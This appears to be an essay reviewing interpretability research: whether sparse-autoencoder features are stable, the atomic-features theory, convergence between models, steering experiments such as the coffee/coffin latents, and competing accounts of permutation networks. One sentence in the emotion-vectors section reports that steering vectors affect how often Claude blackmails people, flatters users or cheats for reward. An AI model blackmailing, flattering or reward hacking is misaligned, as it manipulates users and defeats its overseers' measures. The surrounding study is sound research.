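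Latents in large dictionaries can often be broken down further. This is a more serious problem for the idea of basic units than the incompleteness of a list of 768 entries, which is unsurprising. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe any coloured shape with six latents, using two at a time. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, although they contain no new information.

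To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary vectors of the first, treating them as activations. It represented 49,152 vectors with 2,304 new latents, using about four for each vector. The vector for "Einstein" broke down into latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that begin with E, among others. Given only the labels of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

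However, the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the vectors. Most of the labels for Einstein also fit the German immunologist Paul Ehrlich, so some of what distinguishes the two men may be in the unexplained 45%. A sparse autoencoder also breaks any input into a short sum of parts, whether or not the input is really made of them. As a check, Leask and colleagues compared the parts with the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, trained directly on GPT-2, and found that they were similar. But the two autoencoders used similar methods on closely related data, so this is the weaker kind of agreement.

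They conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. They studied only two language models and none of the very large dictionaries.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a network could have one fixed list of features and still produce most of this instability. They start from a single postulate. If f(x) is the activation for a text x, then for every possible text:

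f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

The a's are M fixed directions, called atoms. Each z is the strength of one atom in the text. The z's are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero at once. The atoms must be distinct enough that no combination of up to 2K of them nearly cancels out. The opening example's three spokes, set 120 degrees apart, meet this condition if only one feature is ever present (K = 1), but fail if two can be present together (K = 2), because the condition then covers all three spokes, which add up to zero.

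In short form, the postulate is f(x) = Az(x). Now suppose that someone proposes another dictionary, B, with m directions. It also describes every text exactly, f(x) = Bu(x), and never uses more than k directions at once. The uniqueness theorem states that B must be the same as A, apart from the order of the entries, if any of these is true:

- m = M and k = K
- k < K
- m < M and k < 2K

For example, suppose a network has 100,000 atoms and uses at most 50 at a time. Any other exact dictionary, of any size, must use at least 50 atoms for some text, and one with fewer than 100,000 atoms must use at least 100. Peng and colleagues also had a computer check their proofs.

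The theorem also needs an assumption that Peng and colleagues call richness. Every set of K atoms must occur together in some possible text, and in many different proportions. This rules out "blue square" because no single direction can replace both blue and square when their strengths vary separately. If their strengths were always equal, one direction could replace the pair, and the nine-entry dictionary would give shorter descriptions than the six-entry one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that readers might doubt the postulate because it leads to such a strong conclusion.

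### Why a small dictionary might still contain atoms

Nobody knows how many atoms a real network would have, and any dictionary that researchers train is probably too small. The recovery principle concerns these undersized dictionaries. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary with m entries then contains a close match to atom i whenever:

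pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

The constant C does not depend on m or M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so larger dictionaries contain the common atoms and increasingly rare ones. The result holds for any dictionary whose error is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible, provided that the dictionary may use K entries at a time and that each atom sometimes appears without each of the others.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk from their window every day. If this person had a very small vocabulary, they might invent the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree standing alone, they would then have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which is no shorter than using separate words for tree and sidewalk. This puts some pressure on them to adopt "tree" and "sidewalk" instead.

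How strong that pressure is depends on how the words are counted. Suppose that out of 100 scenes, 90 contain both things, five contain only a tree and five only a sidewalk:

| Vocabulary | Words in the vocabulary | Most words for one scene | Words for 100 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| tree, sidewalk | 2 | 2 | 190 |
| sidewalktree, nosidewalk, notree | 3 | 2 | 110 |

A penalty on every word used favours "sidewalktree", much as the sparsity penalty favoured absorption in the snake example. The theory instead limits the number of words per scene and applies no penalty within that limit. Both vocabularies stay within a limit of two, and the one with "tree" and "sidewalk" is smaller. The recovery principle therefore applies most directly to TopK autoencoders, which have such a limit, and only if researchers set the limit correctly.

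The guarantee is also weak. If the frequency of the atoms falls with the square of their rank, the guarantee covers only about 100 atoms for a dictionary of 10,000 entries when C is 1, and fewer when C is larger. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the atoms.

A second version of the principle covers atoms that come in families, such as "pet", "dog" and "cat", where every dog is also a pet. If the dictionary has one entry for the family, the best choice is a blend that is active on all pets. If it has two, the best choices are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no entry is active on pets in general. If it has three, each atom can have its own entry. A broad category could therefore disappear in a medium-sized dictionary and return in a large one. Nested atoms do not have unique directions, so the theory guarantees only that the entries will be active on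 the right texts.

### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. These models turn each text into a single list of numbers, which search engines use to find texts with similar meanings. They trained TopK autoencoders of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts. The number of active latents rose with autoencoder size, from 32 to 128.

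The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in each of the five larger dictionaries. Comparing when the latents were active, instead of their directions, gave 60% and 66%. In all but the smallest dictionaries, the latents that persisted were usually the more common ones, as the theory also predicts.

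It also predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts will overlap. The researchers first split their datasets into those built from Wikipedia and the rest, then separately split them into two random groups. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across training sets. For comparison, they used principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of these matched, and in a typical comparison about 1% did.

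The last prediction concerns broad and narrow categories. The researchers checked how well the best single latent picked out words by their first one or two letters, cities by continent and country, and species at six levels from kingdom to genus. On average, latents matched the categories best at the two largest sizes, at every level. For words beginning with "a", the broad category also vanished and came back:

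| Latents | "ab" words covered | "ap" words covered | "as" words covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Each row shows how much the best latent for "a" covered. In the medium-sized dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the words instead. But the dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use 128 latents at a time, like the largest. So the category may have returned because of the higher limit, not the larger size. That fits the theory, which requires the correct limit, but it is not clear evidence that size alone brings lost categories back.

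### How far the results support the theory

A persistence of 70% sounds like a contradiction of Paulo and Belrose, but the two results are compatible. The 2,974 persistent Gemini directions are 73% of a dictionary with 4,096 entries and only about 2% of the largest one. Peng and colleagues also retrained three of the Gemini dictionaries with new seeds, and agreement fell with size, as in the earlier study:

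| Latents | Match with another seed | Match in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% |

The smallest dictionary shows why agreement between seeds is weak evidence that a feature is real. At least a third of its latents reappeared with a new seed but were missing from at least one larger dictionary. These latents were reproducible, but they resulted from the dictionary having only 512 entries. Peng and colleagues would call many of them "molecules", meaning blends of several atoms. One of their examples, a latent from the 4,096-entry dictionary, was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate latents for these.

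The match threshold of 0.7 is fairly low. Eysenck's and Gray's axes are 45 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.71. By this rule, extraversion would match impulsivity, neuroticism would match anxiety, and the two systems would count as agreeing completely. The threshold can show that two latents are related, but not that they represent the same feature.

Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat. When the data vary about equally along two directions, a small change in the sample can rotate the components by a large angle in the plane of those directions. Their instability therefore doesn't show that a sparse dictionary can be stable only if the network has atoms to find. Texts about potatoes appear both in Wikipedia and outside it, so any method that gives common topics their own entries would find some of the same topics in both.

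An untrained network would be a better comparison, but the researchers don't report one. This matters because a random network that only added up a random vector for each word would satisfy the postulate, with words as its atoms. Common words would persist in larger dictionaries and across training sets. Some of the Gemini latents clearly go beyond this. One is active on titles about cheese in English, French and Japanese, and a random network would give "cheese" and "fromage" related vectors only by chance. But the figures of 70% and 26% to 59% don't measure how much of the stability comes from training.

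The theorems assume that atoms exist, so they cannot settle whether atoms do. Someone who thinks that networks represent colour or time as a continuous shape rejects that assumption, so the proofs give them no reason to change their mind. Peng and colleagues reply that atoms that tend to be active together can produce such shapes, and that small sets of latents reproduced the shapes for dates and colours. But an autoencoder can also reproduce a continuous curve by cutting it into pieces, so that result does not favour either view.

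The predictions are also loose, because they require only that "many" latents persist or overlap. A figure of 40% would have counted as a success too. Embedding models may also be unusually favourable cases, since they are trained to place texts on similar topics close together. The researchers suggest testing the activations inside ordinary language models next.

### Agreement between different networks

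Two networks with different designs and training are more independent than two autoencoders for one network. Peng and colleagues compared the largest dictionaries for Gemini and Nemotron by checking when their latents were active on the same texts, because directions in two networks have no common coordinates. About 11,000 of 131,072 latents (8%) matched with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) matched with a correlation of at least 0.5. The matches included latents for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and the plant genus milkvetch.

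Other researchers compare how networks arrange their representations of data, rather than comparing individual features. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that networks trained on different data, even images and text, become more alike as they become more capable, because they are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things people see are shadows of perfect forms.

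"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The researchers gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each picture and its caption, they listed the ten other items with the most similar activations in each model, then counted how many were on both lists. More capable language models shared more of these neighbours with vision models.

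This measure compares relations, which a structural realist would trust more than individual categories. Rotating all the activations in one model would leave every neighbour the same but could change every latent, so even perfect agreement on neighbours would not show that two networks have the same features.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Besides comparing neighbours, researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items. With a limited number of items, CKA is above zero even for unrelated networks, and it rises with the number of dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Larger models have more dimensions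 and more layers, so both practices raise their scores.

To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and took the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded. The calibrated score is:

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

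Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a τ of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.45 with a τ of 0.35. The large model has the higher raw score, but its calibrated score is 0.15, lower than the small model's 0.22.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation between shared neighbours and capability stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched vision models more closely in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

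Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), however, point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that this is a coarse test of local similarity. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1% of the collection, so a picture of a car may have any other vehicle as a neighbour. In their version of the test, a vision model and a language model shared an average of 1.35 of ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. When they searched among 15 million items instead, the average fell to 0.08. In a collection that large, the vision model's nearest neighbours for a car might be cars in the same pose, while the language model's might be captions about the same make. Two vision models continued to agree with each other as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that models of images and text have the same broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also found that the gain in agreement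 from more capable language models levels off among recent ones.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply to both criticisms. They argue that calibrating the best match over all layers can subtract too much from large models, because the layers with the highest chance scores set τ. In one family of language models, this calibration turned a rising trend in CKA into a falling one. When they chose the middle or last layer in advance, calibration did not change the trend's direction, so they regard global convergence as an open question. They also attribute at least part of the drop in the larger collection to each item's ten nearest neighbours being closer to it there.

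Another study, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), separates agreement about relations from agreement about distances, both locally and globally. Its global measure links all the items into a tree with the shortest possible total length and counts the links two models share. Shi, Han and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the global measure mostly repeats the local one. The best-supported conclusion for now is that capable models agree on broad groupings.

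### What shared data can explain

Physicians in Baghdad and Paris agreed about the four humors because both had learned them from Galen. Different language models also learn from many of the same books and websites, so two models may both represent tariffs because people write about tariffs as a topic, whether or not an economist would choose that category. Their agreement is good evidence that the category helps predict human writing. It doesn't show that another set of categories would do worse, since neither model was made to use one.

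Vision models depend less on language, though to varying degrees. Of the five families Gröger and colleagues used, two learned from captions, one from labels people chose for the pictures, and two from pictures alone. Even pictures without text show what people thought worth photographing, usually with one object near the centre. But a model trained only on pictures can't have learned to group dogs together from the word "dog". When it and a language model both group dogs together, the most likely explanation is that dogs look alike and people write about them in similar ways.

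Peng and colleagues suggest a different explanation for agreement, that any efficient system of short descriptions is pushed towards the same concepts. Their evidence is that essentially all human languages have words for things such as rivers, knees and drinking. That may be part of the explanation, but languages could also share these words because people everywhere have knees and need water. A better test would compare networks that have the same pressure towards short descriptions but very different data, or the same data and no such pressure.

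Convergence also doesn't show that the labels are correct. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (*Xeno-Interpretability*, 2026) point out that two networks could learn the same distinction without people having an adequate description of it. Even a familiar label could be wrong for both networks. For example, the matching latents labeled "trade tariffs" in Gemini and Nemotron might both respond to any dispute between governments over money, and their correlation would be just as high.

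## Does changing a feature and seeing an effect prove it real?

Two autoencoders can both learn a latent that the network doesn't use. To test whether a feature has any effect, researchers change it partway through a computation and compare the result with the network's normal output. Steering a network this way proves something about the feature, but usually less than the feature's label implies. The case for treating it as proof that the feature is real resembles Ian Hacking's reason for believing in electrons, which was that experimenters could use them.

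### Removing, swapping and adding

Take the activation x = (3, 1) and the direction d = (0.6, 0.8) from the opening example, where the projection was 2.6. Researchers can change that projection in three ways:

| Intervention | Calculation | New activation | New projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | x − 2.6d | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 |
| Swap in the value 1 from another input | x + (1 − 2.6)d | (2.04, −0.28) | 1 |
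| Add 5 (steering) | x + 5d | (6, 5) | 7.6 |

Removal tests whether the network needs the information. A swap inserts a value from one real text while the network processes another, to test whether the network treats the second text as if it had a property of the first. Steering is the easiest of the three to demonstrate, but it can push an activation far beyond any value that real text produces.

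An experiment of this sort can support three different claims:

| Claim | What a researcher has to show |
|---|---|
| Influence: the vector affects behaviour | Changing it alters the output more than random changes of the same size do |
| Specificity: the effect fits the label | The output changes as the label implies, and unrelated behaviour stays the same |
| Ordinary use: the network relies on this vector for this purpose | The vector varies with the property in unmodified text, and changes within its normal range have the expected effect |

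The board edits in Othello-GPT gave good evidence of specificity because the game's rules determined the correct effect in advance. But successful editing doesn't show that a dictionary is the right one, since autoencoders whose vectors had to stay near their random starting points did as well on causal editing as fully trained ones.

### Coffee and coffins

Templeton and colleagues produced the best-known steering results in 2024. They held a latent labelled "transit infrastructure" in Claude 3 Sonnet at five times its maximum activity and asked the model for the best way to get to the grocery store down the street. Its answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". This shows that the latent can influence the model's output in a somewhat specific way. It is weak evidence that the model ordinarily uses the latent this way, because the latent was so much more active than usual.

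Later that year Durmus and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied 29 latents. Steering with one labelled "Neutrality and impartiality" reduced the social bias the model showed on a test, and moderate steering did little harm to the model's general knowledge. But they warned that a latent with a label about discrimination might affect discriminatory outputs without reliably increasing or reducing them.

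Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that a latent with no effect would pass that last test. They repeated the 2024 work on the open model Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. Another language model, o4-mini, had written the labels.

The basic results held up. A latent in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more active on sentences more closely about coffee. Adding the coffee vector at a strength of 2 changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Subtracting it removed coffee from an answer about Swedish breakfasts. Latents for sadness, for lists and for phrases like "would have" also worked as labelled.

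Others did not:

| Label | What Ronge and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" (layer 29) | Active on "coff", including in "coffin" |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | Active on "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | Active on "exposure" in photography too |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Inactive on "coffee" alone, but active on "cup of poison" |
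| "references to pigeons and airborne topics" | Steering changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin |

The "coffin" case is the most instructive, because steering worked. When the researchers subtracted the vector from a prompt about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The vector influenced the output, and the effect matched where the latent was active, but the label was wrong. Someone who tested the vector only on prompts about drinks would probably have seen coffee disappear from the answers and taken that as confirmation of the label.

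Labels were also a poor guide to differences between latents. Layer 18 had five latents with labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten phrases to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for café culture. The latent with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five sets. This may be because the labels describe where a latent is active. Ronge and colleagues note that in the 2024 work, a latent's activity predicted the result of removing it much less accurately than an estimate based on its effect on the output did.

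The effect of steering also depended heavily on its strength. The model normally gave baseball as its favourite sport. A tennis vector changed the answer to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis only at strength 2. A latent for coffee and health produced coffee at strength 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6 and 8, where the grammar started to break down. Steering tended to produce chaotic output in early layers and to have little effect in late ones.

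These examples come from a small, hand-picked set, so they can't show how common such failures are. Some may not be failures of the latent, because the model picks its words partly at random and Ronge and colleagues used a single random seed. A small push in almost any direction might have turned baseball into soccer. They argue that a few easily found faults are still a concern if people want to use steering for safety, and that researchers should concentrate on predicting the effects of an intervention, as drug regulators do. That seems right for controlling a model, but reliable effects wouldn't establish what the vector represents.

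### Emotion words

Anthropic's largest recent study of this kind, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), examines categories much closer to the four temperaments. It started with 171 English words such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way. The researchers averaged the activations over each word's stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed the directions along which neutral text varied most. This left one vector per word.

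The vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary. In one prompt, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg, increased the projection on the "terrified" vector in later layers.

To test the vectors' influence, the researchers had the model choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over another half the time, it would choose it 77% of the time after a gain of 212 and 15% of the time after a loss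 of 303.

There is also some evidence that the model uses these vectors when it isn't being steered. Across 35 vectors, those that best predicted the model's choices without steering also tended to change those choices most when added (a correlation of 0.85). The researchers report that the vectors also influence how often the model blackmails people, flatters users or cheats to get a reward.

None of this shows that the 171 words are the right categories. The procedure returns a vector for any word the model can write stories about. If the list had included "choleric" and "phlegmatic", those words would have had vectors too, and adding the "choleric" vector might well have lowered the scores.

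Preference is also a single scale, so someone who sorted the vectors only into pleasant and unpleasant could probably have predicted much of what steering did. The axis along which the vectors varied most accounted for 26% of their variation and had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. A second axis, related to intensity, accounted for 15%. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because even a simple analysis of the emotion words might produce similar axes. The remaining 59% could include, for example, a distinction between fear and anger. To test whether the model uses that distinction, researchers would need a behaviour that fear and anger affect differently.

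Emotion words may also mean something different when people apply them to a model. A sad person usually stays sad for a while, even when talking about something else. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors instead track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage. They also trained a separate classifier to detect a speaker's lasting emotion, including in dialogues where the speaker hid it or talked about something unrelated. On held-out dialogues, it picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. But the passages it scored highest in ordinary documents had little emotional content, so the researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of its training data.

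The paper doesn't rule out a lasting state that the model stores in some other form, and it stresses that its results don't imply that the model feels anything. The interventions support the claim that Claude uses a concept of sadness when it decides what to write, but not the claim that Claude is sad.

### The right effect by the wrong route

An intervention can have exactly the effect that its label predicts because it activates a route that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose a layer holds three numbers, u, v and w. Both u and v are 1 for a sad text and −1 for a cheerful one, and w is always 0. The later layers ignore v and compute u + 2w, so they normally rely on u alone. Now a researcher swaps the projection on the direction (0, 0.71, 0.71), which combines v and w, from a cheerful text into a sad one:

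| | u | v | w | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad text | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheerful text | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sad text after the swap | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The output is now what a cheerful text would give. The direction also distinguishes sad from cheerful texts perfectly, so it would pass a probing test. But the network never uses it to tell them apart. The swap took information from v, which has no effect, and used it to change w, which no text ever changes. Makelov and colleagues warned about such "interpretability illusions" in 2024. In this example, the researcher could find the problem by swapping v and w separately, since neither swap would change the output.

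Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. Information can look irrelevant when a researcher removes only one copy of it, as in Jiang's deletion experiments. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If two people each set fire to the same house, both are responsible, even though the house would still have burned down if only one of them had done it.

Redundancy can also make removal and steering seem to contradict each other. Suppose the later layers compute the smaller of 1 and p + q, and a sad text sets both p and q to 1. Removing p by setting it to 0 leaves the output at 1, because q is still 1. Adding 1 to p in a neutral text, where both are 0, raises the output from 0 to 1. Both results are correct because the network uses both p and q, and either is enough to bring the output to 1.

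### A map that fits any algorithm

Researchers often want to test a whole algorithm instead of a single feature. For example, a network might receive two pairs of items and have to determine whether both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the answers. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, researchers run it on two inputs and swap the part of the activation that supposedly holds the answer for the first pair between the two runs. If the network works this way, its output should change exactly as the algorithm's would. The share of swaps for which this happens is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

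The answer may not sit in particular neurons, so researchers first translate the activations into new coordinates, make the swap there and translate back. They usually allow only a linear translation, such as a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped that restriction. They proved that, under certain assumptions, for any algorithm for the task and any network that solves it perfectly, some translation makes the algorithm fit the network.

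The most important assumptions are that every input produces a different activation, and that at each layer, every possible output has some activation that leads to it. (The others are that the inputs can be listed, that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers, and that the network solves the task.) A sufficiently flexible translation can then work like a lookup table, identifying the input from the activation and giving the intermediate answer the algorithm would have computed. After the swap, it finds an activation that makes the later layers give the output the algorithm requires. The fit is perfect, but the translation itself is computing the algorithm's steps.

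The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a translation from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. In experiments, though, Sutter and colleagues often learned translations that did work on new inputs. They tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". With a flexible translation, a simple algorithm for this task fitted models with random weights perfectly on test sentences, even though those models can't do the task. An algorithm for the matching task fitted a random network more than 80% of the time.

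One proposed algorithm for the matching task started by copying the first item, and its accuracy stayed near 50% even with the flexible translation. Sutter and colleagues think a more powerful translation would have succeeded.

Linear translations were much more informative. On the largest Pythia model Sutter and colleagues tested, linear translations became more accurate as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only once training was complete. A flexible enough translation was almost perfect from the start. Restricting the test to linear translations therefore makes it meaningful, but researchers then have to assume that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

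*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the assumption some support. It notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do. The lack of examples may partly reflect where researchers have looked. The theorem undermines the idea that a successful swap is enough evidence by itself, however the researcher found it. It doesn't directly undermine steering with a single vector, because that is a linear intervention.

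### Two accounts of the same weights

Researchers have also disagreed about networks small enough for them to examine every weight. The task was to combine two permutations, or rearrangements, of five things. Imagine five people in numbered seats. Permutation b moves them first, and then permutation a moves them again:

| Starting seat | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b moves its occupant to | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
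| a moves its occupant to | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| b and then a | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

For example, if one permutation moves the person in seat 5 to seat 4, and the next moves the person in seat 4 to seat 1, the combined permutation moves the person in seat 5 to seat 1. Five people can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs of permutations. The network receives a pair, a and b, and gives each of the 120 permutations a score for being the combined one. It has one hidden layer, where each neuron computes ReLU(L(a) + R(b)). L and R are learned lists of 120 numbers, one for each permutation. The output layer adds up the neurons' contributions to each score.

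Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks using representation theory. A representation, in this mathematical sense, assigns a matrix (a table of numbers) to each permutation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. The simplest useful one assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of two-person swaps and −1 to the rest. Another, the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices. Writing ρ(a) for the matrix of a, they proposed that the network finds ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them and gives each candidate c the score:

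Score = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

Here c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. For the standard representation, this sum is the number of seats where c matches the correct answer, minus 1. The correct answer therefore scores 5 − 1 = 4. A candidate with two people swapped matches in three seats and scores 2.

They had several kinds of evidence from one network they studied closely. The formula, applied to the two representations, accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and the same representations accounted for practically all of the input weights. The researchers could recover the product matrices almost exactly from the neurons' activity. When they removed the part of that activity corresponding to the standard product matrix, the network's loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the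 parts that corresponded to ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately made no difference.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the lists L and R contained only a few distinct values. In one of their examples, put in terms of seats, a neuron has these values:

| Seat k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
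|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L(a), if a moves the person in seat k to seat 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| R(b), if b moves the person in seat 5 to seat k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In the permutations above, b moves the person in seat 5 to seat 4, and a moves the person in seat 4 to seat 1. The neuron therefore computes −2 + 2 = 0 and is inactive. If a had instead moved the person in seat 2 to seat 1, the sum would have been 2 + 2 = 4, and the neuron would have been active. The sum is zero exactly when the person from seat 5 ends up in seat 1. ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, but a second neuron with all the signs reversed can cover those cases.

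The 24 permutations that move the person in seat 5 to seat 1 form a coset. A coset is the set you get by combining every member of a subgroup, such as the 24 permutations that leave seat 1 alone, with the same permutation. On this account, an active pair of neurons means the answer is not in a certain coset, and the last layer raises the scores of the permutations outside it. There are 25 cosets of this kind, one for each combination of starting seat and final seat, and together they identify the answer.

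Stander and colleagues trained 128 of these networks and 100 more on permutations of six things. The values of more than 99% of the neurons depended mainly on the cosets of some subgroup. Removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks and reduced it to 98% or 99% in the other two. They found no sign that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, except for the single numbers 1 and −1.

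They also explained why the network's scores had looked like evidence for representation theory. The number of cosets, out of 25, that contain both the correct answer and a candidate c equals the number of seats on which the two agree. This count is therefore always 1 more than the value given by the formula with the standard representation. Adding 1 to every score doesn't change which candidate scores highest, so the scores can't show which account is right.

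### How the dispute narrowed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that both groups had correctly described the individual neurons. We can picture the standard representation as five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space, one for each seat. A permutation of the seats shuffles these vectors. Projecting them onto a line can give the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, as in the neuron above. That neuron takes one value on each coset, as Stander and colleagues found, and its values are also weighted sums of the entries in the 4 × 4 matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues found.

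Each account explained something the other did not. If we added 1 to all the neuron's L values and subtracted 1 from all its R values, it would do the same job, and the new values would still depend only on the cosets. So cosets don't explain why the values average zero, but the standard representation does. Representation theory alone doesn't explain why there are only five values, because a weighted sum of matrix entries could easily take far more. Wu and colleagues proved that a list of values has both properties exactly when it comes from projecting a set of vectors that the representation shuffles.

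Their account also describes how the neurons work together, which Chughtai and colleagues had left largely unexplained. There is at least one neuron for every pair of vectors in the set, and all of them use the same line. This explains why the networks Chughtai and colleagues studied learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The smallest set of vectors for the standard representation has 5 members and needs 5² = 25 neurons, while the smallest set for the other has 10 and needs 100.

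Wu and colleagues then tested the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support their account. They repeated them on networks that add numbers modulo 53, where the count returns to 0 after 52. Because 53 is prime, this system has no subgroups that could divide it into useful cosets, so the coset account must be false there. These are the average accuracies:

| Intervention | Permutations | Addition modulo 53 |
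|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' learned vectors | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Stander and colleagues had considered the last result especially strong evidence for the coset account because the loss also fell. On that account, the loss falls because the absolute value lets one neuron replace two with opposite signs. But the loss also fell in the networks that can't use cosets. The interventions all had the effects the coset account predicted, but they would have had the same effects if the account had been wrong. Wu and colleagues concluded that such experiments can be strong evidence against an explanation but are weaker evidence for one.

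They proposed a stricter test in which an explanation has to help prove how accurate the network is. Checking all 14,400 pairs gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should let a program do less checking and still guarantee nearly the same accuracy. In their explanation, the correct answer wins by the same margin for every pair, so the program can test one pair in an idealised network and then calculate how far the real network could differ from it.

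Across 100 networks trained on permutations, checking every pair took an average of 2.2 seconds, and the program based on the new account took 0.75 seconds. That program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. A program based on cosets gave no guarantee for any of them. This doesn't refute the coset account, because Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn it into a program and may have made overly pessimistic choices.

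For about half of the networks, the new account guaranteed nothing either. Wu and colleagues found that in many of these, the neurons didn't all use the same line, or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Yet the neurons in all 100 networks fitted both earlier descriptions, so no one could have told from those descriptions that half of the networks worked differently.

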